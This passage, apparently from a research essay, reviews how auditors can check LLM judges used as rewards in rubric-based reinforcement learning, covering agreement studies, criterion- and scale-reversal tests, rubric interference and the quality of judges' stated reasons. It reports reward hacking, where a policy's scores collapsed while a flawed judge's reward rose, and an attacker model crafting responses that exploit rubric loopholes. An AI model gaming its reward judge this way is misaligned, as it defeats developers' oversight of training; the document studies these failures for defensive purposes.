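Two of the paper's examples show what an auditor can do with such a judge. In one, the question asks for the main process that releases energy in stars, and the response is a single line about hydrogen fusing into helium. A criterion also requires the response to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The written verdict was a pass, and the probe's was a fail. Anyone who reads the criterion and the response can see without a rationale that the probe is right.

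In the other example, from quantum mechanics, the response plainly gives a wavefunction that decays on both sides of the origin, as the criterion requires, but the probe marks it as failing. An auditor who knows some physics can see that this verdict is wrong, but not what to edit to fix it. The criterion is clear and the response is correct, so the fault is somewhere in the probe's vector of learned weights, and the auditor has nothing to read that would narrow it down.

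The 1.7-billion-parameter probe did well as a reward. The policy trained with it reached 0.643, compared with 0.594 for the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge. Training with the judge took 10.7 times as much judging time.

The gap between the two policies deserves little weight. The test had only 100 prompts, and the 95 percent intervals, 0.573 to 0.708 and 0.523 to 0.662, overlap substantially. GPT-4o also graded the final policies, which favours a judge trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions, which is more reassuring about the overall improvement.

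Neither judge in this comparison gave reasoning, since the larger one also answered only "Yes" or "No". The experiment shows that a policy can learn from verdicts without reasons, but not whether long reasoning would have produced a better reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without written critiques in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* and found mostly small differences in the trained policies.

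A probe on the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced GPT-4o's verdicts better than the small probe did, at 0.864, yet the policy trained on its rewards reached only 0.506. Xie and colleagues examined a sample of saved groups and found that the large probe had given nearly the same reward to every response in a group, which leaves GRPO with almost nothing to learn from. An auditor could have found this problem faster from a spreadsheet of the rewards than by reading rationales one at a time.

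### Would a second reader give the same verdict?

So far the auditor has rechecked verdicts as if each criterion had one right answer. But if two competent people can apply the same criterion to the same response and disagree, an auditor who disagrees with the judge hasn't necessarily found a mistake.

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 finance and law experts write 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Each criterion had to test a single thing, contain all the information needed to apply it, and have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on. Independent experts reviewed the finished criteria and judged 93.9 percent of them valid.

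It is much easier to agree that a criterion is good than to agree on whether a response meets it. On 101 tasks, two experts and several language-model judges graded the same responses. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. The two experts had a kappa of 0.589, which would mean they gave the same verdict roughly 79 percent of the time if each passed about half the criteria. The kappa for agreement with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

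Two of the judges agreed with an expert as well as another expert did, but disagreement between experts makes the verdicts harder to audit. If a lawyer rechecks a hundred verdicts and disputes twenty, another lawyer might have disputed about as many, and the verdicts alone don't show which of the twenty are the judge's mistakes. A rationale could at least show whether the judge missed a passage or read the criterion differently.

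People can agree much more closely than this. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 criterion checks. The checks cover research reports and the logs of coding agents, AI systems that edit software over many steps. Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4 percent of the items, a kappa of 0.808.

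The researchers took two steps that helped produce the 90.4 percent. They removed about 6 percent of the original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as one that demanded the most up-to-date information without giving a date. They also trained the annotators and gave them a written guideline, which told them, for instance, to accept clear paraphrases and not to count a plan to do something as having done it. These rules settle many disputes but aren't in the criteria, so an auditor who has only the rubric is missing part of the standard the annotators used.

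The best judges did about as well as the annotators. On a scale where guessing scores 50, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 94.7 on the research reports, and GPT-5.4 reached 89.4 on the coding logs. The annotator groups averaged 94.5 and 90.5, respectively, against the final, adjudicated labels.

### When rechecking is expensive

RuVerBench also gives a rough idea of how long it takes to check a verdict without a rationale as a guide. The research reports average 7,100 tokens and the coding logs 49,400. Labelling took about 500 person-hours, or about six minutes per label for each of the two groups. At that rate, an auditor would need around twelve hours to check the verdicts for a single training prompt with 16 responses and seven or eight criteria.

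Peng and colleagues give a condensed version of a real case. A coding assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses and cites the rule by name. The criterion is whether the assistant avoids quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge passes the response on the grounds that the assistant refused to reveal secrets.

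An auditor with only the verdict would see one pass among many and would have to read the log to learn that it's wrong. With the judge's one-line reason, the auditor could spot the mistake immediately without the log, because the reason is about secrets and the criterion is about instructions.

The researchers also used reasons to diagnose errors, comparing judges' justifications with human ones and finding two common faults. Some judges accepted partial evidence as full compliance, and some added requirements that weren't in the criterion, such as particular wording. An auditor who sees only a 0 can't easily tell whether the judge invented a requirement or read carelessly, though the first problem calls for a firmer instruction to the judge and the second perhaps for a better judge.

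The strongest judges on RuVerBench mostly made different mistakes. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of three of them, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and found an average overlap of 16.1 percent on research reports and 20.6 percent on coding logs. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 96.0 percent for Jev, which covers only Jev's most confident errors, most of them on items that divided human raters. RuVerBench had already dropped the criteria most open to interpretation. Judges may settle on the same reading when a criterion allows several, and make different mistakes when it doesn't. If so, a second silent judge would be a useful check on clear criteria but a poor one on vague criteria.

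### Vague criteria and borderline responses

The obvious remedy is to find the vague criteria and rewrite them. The audit by Xie and colleagues seems to support this, since disagreements there clustered in qualities like completeness and clarity. It also suggests that the disagreements may not matter much to the reward. The human auditor matched GPT-4o on 90.9 percent of verdicts by weight, but when the verdicts were added up, the two agreed on which of two responses was better in 48 of 50 pairs. (All 50 pairs had different GPT-4o scores, so there were no ties to argue over.)

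Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by physicians on 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of the cases. The choice of criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variation in disagreement, which suggests that a few badly worded criteria were not the main cause. Value-laden wording made a small difference, and the physicians' individual strictness explained very little of how they voted.

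The response mattered more. Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on those in between. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because disagreement can be highest when half the physicians pass a response. But a weaker version of the pattern remained after a check designed to remove that effect. Missing context in the conversation also more than doubled the odds of a split.

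Physicians had already vetted these 34 criteria through a consensus process, so the study can't show that a vague criterion like "helpful" would work as well as a word limit. It does show that a reasonably careful criterion can be clear when applied to one response and no help with the next. For example, "clear to a non-specialist" is enough to decide the verdict on a summary full of undefined accounting terms, but if the summary has only one such term, the auditor would want to know how the judge assessed it. No rewording of the criterion is likely to cover every term.

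### Clearer for the judges, no closer to the experts

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested the remedy directly, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. They split existing rubrics into 75 smaller criteria and had five language-model judges apply them. An editor model then rewrote the criteria the judges disagreed on most, up to half of each rubric and at most five. The editor was given the judges' answers and rationales but no human ratings.

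On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, the rewriting raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 from 0.577, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The choice of criteria mattered, since agreement was 0.074 higher than in a control condition where the editor rewrote the same number of other criteria. But the judges came no closer to the experts, as the correlation between the two groups' scores changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On HealthBench and a set of chat replies, the rewriting had no effect that met the study's criteria.

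The likely reason is that when a criterion has two readings, the editor has to pick one, and the judges' disagreement doesn't show which one the experts meant. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the ambiguous criteria, then using human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

Rewriting a criterion may still help an auditor even when it settles on the wrong reading, because that reading is now written down and an expert can object to it. The study did not test whether people find the rewritten criteria easier to apply, since no one was asked to use them. It measured agreement among judges and between judges and existing human ratings.

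The rubric and verdict are not always enough to check a decision. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does *not* ask the user follow-up questions. While preparing the study, the researchers wrote a deliberately bad response made up only of follow-up questions, and both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna passed it. Anyone who reads the criterion and the response can see that both verdicts are wrong.

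Haiku also wrote an explanation. It correctly noted that the response fails because it asks follow-up questions, but then gave the verdict "true", apparently taking "criterion met" to mean that the failure had occurred. A developer who reads this can see that the criterion should be stated positively or should specify which answer means a pass. Luna returned only a score of 1, so Han and Kim could not tell whether it had made the same mistake or misread the response.

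## Whether the verdict follows the written criterion

Haiku and Luna both passed a response that broke the only criterion in their prompt. An auditor can read the rubric and know roughly what the policy is learning as long as such mistakes are rare. If they are common, the policy is learning a different standard from the one in the rubric. The rubric argument rules this out with its third premise, that the verdict depends only on the rubric and the response.

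### Two conditions for a valid judge

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict must stay the same under edits that preserve what it is supposed to measure, and must change under edits that alter it. They turn the conditions into two probabilities for a judge J:

S = Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)], over edits T that leave the correct verdict as it was

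R = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)], over edits T that change the correct verdict

Here x is the response. Summary A scores 0 on the criterion about invented claims. Putting A into bullet points should not change that score, but deleting the sentence about renegotiated loans should raise it to 1.

Neither number means much without the other. A judge that fails every summary has a perfect S and an R of zero, and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse scores. Research on judge bias has mostly measured S, by checking whether verdicts change with length, formatting or response order.

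Chen and colleagues tested how well seven judges can tell whether a claim goes further than its evidence. Some of their edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more certain, for example by deleting a "may". Three annotators labelled the edits, and the researchers kept only those that a majority read as intended. They also set each judge's pass mark so that the judge kept its verdict on at least 90 percent of the harmless edits.

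On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5 percent of the harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9 percent of the edits that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on the edits that mattered, changing its verdict on 56.1 percent of them. Edits that strengthened a quantifier changed the verdict 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.0 percent for edits that removed a hedge.

This test is hard because the edits are often only a word or two. A judge that misses a missing "may" could still detect an invented loan agreement. Some changes may also have been missed because the judge lowered its score, but not enough to cross the pass mark. Even so, a verdict that stays the same under harmless edits is poor evidence that the judge is tracking the criterion.

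Chen and colleagues edited only the response. Testing whether the verdict follows the criterion also requires editing the criterion while keeping the response fixed.

### Predicting verdicts without seeing the response

For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, researchers at IIT Madras edited both. Their judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and most of their material came from HealthBench. They first ran a simpler experiment, training a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the response.

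It did much better than chance. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which of four models had written the responses. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on passes and accuracy on fails, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers also found better-than-chance accuracy on a benchmark of research questions.

A judge that applied every criterion correctly could also produce this result, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Nearly every board summary might be under 150 words, for example, while few name all three main risks. Anyone who had seen a few hundred of this judge's verdicts could then predict a pass for length and a fail for risks without reading a summary. The criteria that drew fails were also longer on average, and longer criteria often ask for more. The researchers accept that differences in difficulty could explain the result, so they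 went on to reverse the responses and the criteria.

### Reversing the response, then the criterion

To reverse the response, they took 500 conversations with one criterion each and had another small model, Mistral-7B, write one response to each that met the criterion and one that broke it. Qwen correctly passed the first and failed the second in 37.7 percent of the 493 usable pairs. It passed both in 21.7 percent, failed both in 22.7 percent, and passed only the second in 17.8 percent.

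Random guessing would get 25 percent of the pairs right, so 37.7 percent is a weak result. The counts imply that Qwen gave the intended verdict on about 60 percent of the individual responses. Some of the apparent errors may have arisen because Mistral wrote a "good" response that didn't meet the criterion. The researchers checked the pairs by hand but acknowledge that faulty responses and ambiguous criteria may have contributed. Some of the backwards verdicts could also come from the confusion over "met" that Haiku showed with the follow-up questions.

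For the criterion test, Mistral rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite. Qwen judged the same responses from Gemma and LLaMA under both wordings.

| Outcome | Gemma's responses | LLaMA's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Met under both wordings | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Not met under both wordings | 82.4% | 64.7% |

The flip rates are very low, but the other two rows change how to interpret them. Qwen hardly ever passed a response under both wordings, so almost all of its unchanged verdicts were "not met" both times. The counts also imply that when Qwen passed a response under the original criterion, it usually failed that response under the reversed one, at least 84 percent of the time for Gemma's responses and at least 69 percent for LLaMA's.

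This table could come from a judge that returns "not met" almost regardless of the criterion, or from one that correctly applies both wordings to a response that fails both. Suppose Mistral reverses "names all three main risks" into "names none of the main risks". Summary B names two of the three, so it fails both criteria, and a perfect judge would return "not met" both times. If the reversal were instead "leaves out at least one main risk", exactly one of the two wordings would have to hold, and a judge that failed B twice would be wrong. The researchers confirmed by hand that the meanings were reversed, but a response can still fall between opposites like "all" and "none".

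So the 16.8 percent probably overstates how often Qwen ignored the criterion, and nobody can tell from the published counts by how much. The response test is better evidence against Qwen, since each of its pairs has one right answer if Mistral performed its task correctly.

Results from a 7-billion-parameter judge are also weak evidence about the judges a large developer would use. The best judges on RuVerBench did about as well as the human annotators, which would be hard if they ignored the criteria, though that benchmark leaves out ambiguous criteria. Based on the evidence, I think strong judges mostly follow clear criteria.

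 They are less dependable when a small change in wording alters the right answer, as the seven judges in Chen and colleagues' study showed.

### Turning the scale upside down

Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no, and the rubric defines each number. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether judges follow those definitions or just treat high numbers as good. They reversed the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and kept the criteria the same. A judge that follows the text should now give an excellent response a 1. To compare the two runs, they converted each reversed score s back to the original scale with 6 − s.

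Judges also disagree with themselves when nothing has changed, so Kim and colleagues ran the normal scale twice and measured the deficit

Δ = A_floor − A_flip

A_floor is the share of identical scores between the two runs on the normal scale. A_flip is the share between a normal run and a run on the reversed scale, after the reversed scores are converted back. On SummEval, GPT-4o-mini gave the same score 90.1 percent of the time across the normal runs but 65.2 percent of the time after the reversal, a deficit of 0.249. GPT-5.4's agreement fell from 86.2 to 81.9 percent, a deficit of about 0.04.

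The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 configurations (seven judges on five benchmarks) and exceeded 0.02, the researchers' threshold for a meaningful effect, in 30. GPT-5.4 did comparatively well on four benchmarks, with deficits between 0 and 0.042, but its deficit was 0.155 on MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale. Size alone didn't help, as the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had larger deficits than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

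The size of the deficit also depended on what the judge was assessing. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency, which means checking a summary's claims against the source, and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge relies less on the numbers when it has something outside the response to check against, but they offer this only as a hypothesis, and safety criteria don't fit it well. If they're right, the deficit should be smaller for a criterion like "makes no claim absent from the report" than for "clear to a non-specialist".

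The obvious fix is to score each response in both directions and average the results. This improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 configurations, but it raised the rank correlation by at most 0.04 and doubles the number of scoring runs.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, also found that changing only the rating scale moved the measured bias in sentiment and toxicity ratings by up to 0.93 points across ten reasoning models. A shift that raised every score equally would do no harm under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean, but it would still mislead an auditor who interpreted a 4 using the rubric's definition.

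Kim and colleagues didn't test yes-or-no verdicts, which have no scale to reverse. The closest equivalent is probably whether a criterion describes something good or bad. Haiku's trouble with the follow-up questions suggests that this can confuse a judge in much the same way.

### Other criteria on the list

When a judge scores the whole rubric at once, one criterion can also affect its verdict on another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Tencent, calls this rubric interference. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts when it scored each criterion in a separate call with its verdicts when it scored the full list in a single call.

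With Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, 88.7 percent of individual verdicts agreed, but only 36 percent of samples kept every verdict, because each response has many criteria. If each of nine verdicts has an 11 percent chance of changing, for example, about a third of samples keep all nine. Llama-3.1-8B kept every verdict in 8 percent of samples. Random variation explains little of this, because repeated runs of the same evaluation agreed at least 98 percent of the time.

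One changed verdict can reorder a group. Suppose the judge correctly fails board summary B for leaving out a risk when it sees that criterion alone, but passes B when it sees all four criteria together. B's reward rises from 0.6 to 1.0, and B overtakes A. Neither the summary nor the criterion has changed, so an auditor checking one against the other would find nothing to explain the new verdict.

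Interference isn't always a mistake, because criteria can clarify each other. Next to a criterion about invented claims, "clear to a non-specialist" is more obviously about wording than about accuracy, so the verdict from the full list may be the better one. This doesn't justify effects of the list's order, which gives the judge no information about what a criterion means. The researchers show a case in which reordering alone flips a verdict.

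An auditor considering hypothetical changes to a rubric can therefore safely change the weights on saved verdicts, but can't assume that deleting a criterion would have left the other verdicts unchanged unless the judge assessed each criterion separately.

### From criterion scores to an overall verdict

When a judge also gives an overall verdict, the rubric may not determine that verdict, even if each criterion determines its own. The judge might score every criterion correctly and then decide overall on some other basis.

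Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measure this with what they call schematic adherence. For each judgment i, they try to predict the overall verdict oᵢ from the criterion scores fᵢⱼ with a linear regression:

oᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ fᵢⱼ + εᵢ

The coefficients βⱼ are the weights that fit the judge's behaviour best, and εᵢ is whatever they fail to explain. The fit is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σᵢ(oᵢ − ō)²

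where ôᵢ is the predicted verdict and ō the average verdict. An R² of 1 means that the criterion scores account for the overall verdict completely, and 0 means that they don't help at all. The researchers also fit a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines criteria in a more complicated way, and report the better of the two.

Suppose a judge gives each of eight board summaries a verdict on two criteria and an overall rating from 1 to 10. Each pattern of verdicts applies to two summaries.

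| Names all risks | No invented claims | Overall ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 and 7 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 and 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 and 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 and 1 | 2 |

The best prediction is 2, plus 4 for naming all the risks, plus 2 for inventing nothing. It gives exactly the averages in the last column, so adding squares and products wouldn't improve the fit. The ratings' squared distances from the overall mean of 5 add up to 60, and their squared distances from the predictions add up to 20, so R² = 1 − 20/60, or about 0.67.

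The second row shows the missing third. Both summaries include every risk and some invented content, but one scores 8 and the other 4. Something other than these two verdicts caused the difference, and the auditor has no record of what it was.

Feuer and colleagues applied the measure to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The judge compares two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then says which is better overall. These were the results:

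| Judge | R² |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

Even the lowest R² values here don't prove that a judge disregarded its own scores. The prompt told the judges to think about how much each criterion should count for the particular task. A judge that did this, and gave correctness more weight on a coding question than on a poem, would look erratic in a regression with one set of weights. Another problem was that, without reasoning, between 13 and 17 percent of DeepSeek's answers couldn't be parsed, and the software recorded those as "no preference".

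The judge may have made good decisions by choosing sensible weights for each question, but if it didn't record the weights, an auditor can't reconstruct those decisions from the scores.

The earlier *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of what those unwritten weights can look like. It gave judges the same five criteria with no instructions about priority. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. These correlations are between models' scores on the whole benchmark, where the noise in single judgments mostly averages out, so the R² for individual verdicts could be much lower. They also don't establish that style drove the overall score, since models that write well may be better at everything.

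The researchers' other experiment is more convincing. They altered one model's responses in two ways. Changing an important fact in each response lowered the model's benchmark score by 13 percent, while rewriting the responses in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96 percent. Someone who read the five criteria would hardly have guessed that sarcasm would lower the score several times as much as a factual error.

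### What a fixed formula guarantees

None of this can happen when the reward is a fixed weighted sum of the verdicts. Regressing the reward on the verdicts then gives β₀ = 0 and each βₖ equal to the criterion's weight wₖ, with every residual zero and R² equal to 1. This is true for any judge, good or bad, as long as the rewards vary and all the responses are scored with the same rubric and weights.

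The guarantee is useful because it helps the auditor locate the fault. If summary A's reward doesn't follow the rubric, the fault must be in one of its four verdicts, because there is no further step where a dislike of the prose could affect the reward.

But the dislike can still affect the verdicts themselves. A judge could decide whether it likes a summary and then mark all four criteria to match. Its R² would be 1 even though the criteria played no part in its decisions. Feuer and colleagues found signs of something like this in their 2025 study, where the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. Some correlation is natural, but it's surprising for conciseness and completeness to correlate so strongly. A fixed formula can't correct this problem, and a high R² doesn't rule it out.

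### Repairs and what they achieved

One approach is to accept the gap and limit its effects. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) uses √(1 − R²) to measure how far a judge strays from its criteria. It then compresses the judge's scores and adds a calibrated amount of random noise, so that small differences caused by the bias no longer look meaningful. This makes sense for a leaderboard whose rankings would otherwise look more certain than they are, but it doesn't help explain a single reward, which now includes random noise.

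Another approach is to change the rubric. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) work with criteria that apply to many prompts, extracted from pairs of responses that people have compared. They try two repairs.

The simpler repair is to drop criteria that don't predict which response people prefer. Length, for instance, may differ between the two responses in many pairs without predicting the preferred one. Keeping only the criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher raised the judges' accuracy at predicting human preferences from 65.0 to 68.6 percent. The selected criteria are a better standard, but the gain doesn't show that the judges follow them more closely. For Qwen3-32B, the smallest judge tested, the selected criteria still gave worse results than no rubric.

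The other repair is to rewrite criteria that are easy to exploit. An attacker model writes responses meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and a separate model, which isn't given the score, decides whether each high-scoring response is an exploit. A repair model then edits the criterion, for example by capping the score in certain cases or stating what should earn no credit. For the board rubric, it might add that a summary can't count as clear if its clarity comes from leaving out a risk. The share of successful attacks fell from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, and agreement between judges barely dropped.

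It is hard to say how much of that improvement comes from the judge following the rubric more closely. Some attacks succeed because the judge misapplies the criterion, and others because the criterion has a loophole even when applied exactly. Closing a loophole makes the rubric a better description of what the developer wants, but only a reversal test would show whether the verdicts depend more on the rubric. In a calibration check, human annotators agreed with only 72.7 percent of the exploits flagged by the model used to identify them.

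A more direct way to repair rubric interference is to change the judge. The Peking University and Tencent researchers have the judge assess the full list of criteria and split its output into one passage per criterion. A slowly updated copy of the judge then processes each passage with only the relevant criterion in its prompt. Training uses no human labels and pushes the judge's word probabilities towards the copy's, so that the judge learns to assess each criterion as if the others weren't there.

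On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, the share of samples in which Qwen3-8B kept every verdict rose from 22 to 59 percent. On HealthBench, it rose only from 22 to 34 percent for the same model, and Qwen3-32B stayed at 36 percent. The method trains the judge to match its own verdicts on single criteria, whether or not they're right. If the judge misses the invented loans in summary A when it is given that criterion alone, the training teaches it to miss them in the full list too.

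## Whether the judge's stated reasons are good reasons

The judge that failed summary A over its figure for legal costs reached the right verdict for a bad reason, since that figure was in the report. The summary deserved to fail because of its invented loans. If the judge had returned only the 0, an auditor would have found those loans and marked the verdict as correct, with no way to see that the judge had misread the figure.

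The judge's oversight matters even though A's reward was correct. A judge that overlooks the figure in the report may also fail a summary that quotes it and contains no invented claims. GRPO would then push the policy away from an accurate response.

To find bad reasons in a judge's rationale, someone has to compare them with the response itself or with the reasons a competent person gave. Checking that the rationale fits the verdict won't reveal them. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, annotators found that rationales matched their verdicts about as often when the verdict was wrong (86.6 percent) as when it was correct (84.7 percent).

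### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

The Qwen team's *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* introduces Rationale Consistency, a score that compares a judge's reasons with people's. The researchers started from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts choose the better of two responses and explain their choice. They had GPT-5 split the explanations for 1,000 pairs into reasons that each make one specific point, and drop vague remarks. Each pair kept three to seven reasons. The judge under test sees the same two responses, lists its five most important reasons and then chooses the better response.

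In the scoring procedure, called MetaJudge, another language model rates how fully each of the judge's reasons covers each human reason, from 0 to 1. A judge could exploit this with one broad reason, such as "B follows the instructions better", that partly covers several human ones. To prevent that, MetaJudge uses each reason at most once and picks the matching π with the highest total:

S = max_π Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈π sᵢⱼ

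Here sᵢⱼ is the rating for human reason i and judge reason j. Rationale Consistency is the average, over N pairs of responses, of the share of human reasons the judge found:

RC = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / nₖ

where nₖ is the number of human reasons for pair k. The score is a kind of recall. A judge loses credit for missing a human reason but not for adding a false one, except that the false one takes up one of its five places.

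The paper's example is a request for "powerful ads" for a product called Tips, about playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The experts and two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, preferred response B.

| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | missed | found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the ads | missed | missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | missed | found |
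| B leaves out playing in advance | missed | found |
| Score | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

o3-mini praised B for, among other things, its emoji, clear labels and a heading that describes the ads as under 100 characters. It criticised A for not mentioning the character count, but didn't count A's characters. Three of A's four ads are too long, and all four would fit without their hashtags.

Both models chose B, so an auditor who saw only the verdicts could not have told the models apart. The rationales suggest that the two models would train a policy differently. If o3-mini's stated reasons are its real ones, a policy could get its ads chosen by writing "Under 100 Characters" above them, whatever their length.

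### What training on verdicts does to reasons

The researchers tested 19 models this way. Some agreed with the experts' choices about equally often but gave very different reasons. For example, o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50 percent lower than o3's, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro. Even the best models scored only about 0.4.

The scores barely changed when DeepSeek-R1 replaced a Qwen model as the grader. The ranking of models was also similar on creative-writing tasks with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85). The measure therefore seems reliable for comparing judges, but the other 60 percent of their reasoning isn't necessarily bad.

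Next, they trained judges with GRPO. One version got a reward of 1 for choosing the response that people preferred and 0 otherwise. The other multiplied that reward by the average precision of the judge's reasons, which is higher when the reasons that match human ones come early in the list. A correct choice with no matching reasons therefore got a reward of 0. With four human reasons, matches in first and second place score (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, while matches in first and third place score (1 + 2/3)/4, about 0.42.

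| Judge | Rationale Consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale Consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 24% |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 21% | 17% |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 37% | 25% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8 to 62.0 percent. According to the researchers, the judge replaced laborious checking with easier cues that still led to the right choice often enough. Rewarding the reasons nearly eliminated one-sided praise, but most of the gain in Rationale Consistency was limited to the kind of data used for training. On creative writing, the gain was only 1.4 points.

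Rewarding the judge for its reasons also improved its choices. On JudgeBench, a set of hard knowledge and reasoning questions, the 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0 percent with these rewards and 75.7 percent without them. A policy scored 69.1 on creative writing when its rewards came from the first version of the judge and 62.0 when they came from the second.

### Spurious correctness

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measure how often a judge picks the better response for a bad reason. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. Response A offers sympathy and a few suggestions in a bulleted list, while B lectures the user about the amygdala. The judge correctly prefers A, but its stated reason is that the bullets make A easier to scan.

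Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness. For each pair i, let lᵢ be the correct choice and l̂ᵢ the judge's choice. A second model compares the judge's rationale with a reference explanation and sets vᵢ to 1 if the rationale identifies the factors that decided the matter, and to 0 if it doesn't. The rate is

S-Corr = Σᵢ 1[l̂ᵢ = lᵢ and vᵢ = 0] / Σᵢ 1[l̂ᵢ = lᵢ]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a judge chooses correctly on 75 of 100 pairs and misses the point in 30 of those 75. Its accuracy is 75 percent and its spurious rate is 30/75, or 40 percent.

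Their main comparison is between RRM-32B, a specialised generative reward model, and Qwen3-14B, a general model less than half its size.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious rate, RRM-32B | Spurious rate, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

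Each judge then provided the reward for training a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its response to another model's and −1 otherwise, with a penalty for excessive length. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following. With RRM-32B, its average score on the same tests collapsed even as the reward rose, which is reward hacking. The judges' benchmark accuracy did not predict this.

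The policy received only +1 or −1 and never saw a rationale, so it isn't obvious why the quality of the reasons should matter here. They probably matter because they show what the judge rewards. If it rewards bullet points, the policy will learn to write them. But the two judges also differ in size and training, so their rationales may not explain the difference in results.

A wider comparison by Lai and colleagues points the same way. For each judge, they calculated the share of pairs on which it had both the right verdict and matching reasons. This share had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, with the performance of the policy trained by that judge, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because they come from a handful of judges, most of them versions of Qwen3.

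Training on verdicts alone again made the reasons worse in some cases. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but also raised its spurious rate from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. R-Align, which rewards the judge only if both the verdict and the reasons pass, lowered the spurious rate to 29.2 percent and raised accuracy to 76.3 percent. However, verdict-only training barely changed the 8-billion-parameter judge's spurious rate on HelpSteer3 (45.8 percent before and 44.6 after).

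The policies differed less than the judges used to train them. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the policy scored 53.9 before training. It reached 59.1 with the original Qwen3-14B as its judge, 59.4 with the version trained only on verdicts, and 61.7 with the R-Align version. The verdict-only judge gave worse reasons than the original but trained a slightly better policy, so the spurious rate can't be the only thing about a judge that affects the policy's score.

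### When there is more than one good reason

Both measures count a reason as good if it matches someone else's, so a judge could give a sound reason of its own and still fail.

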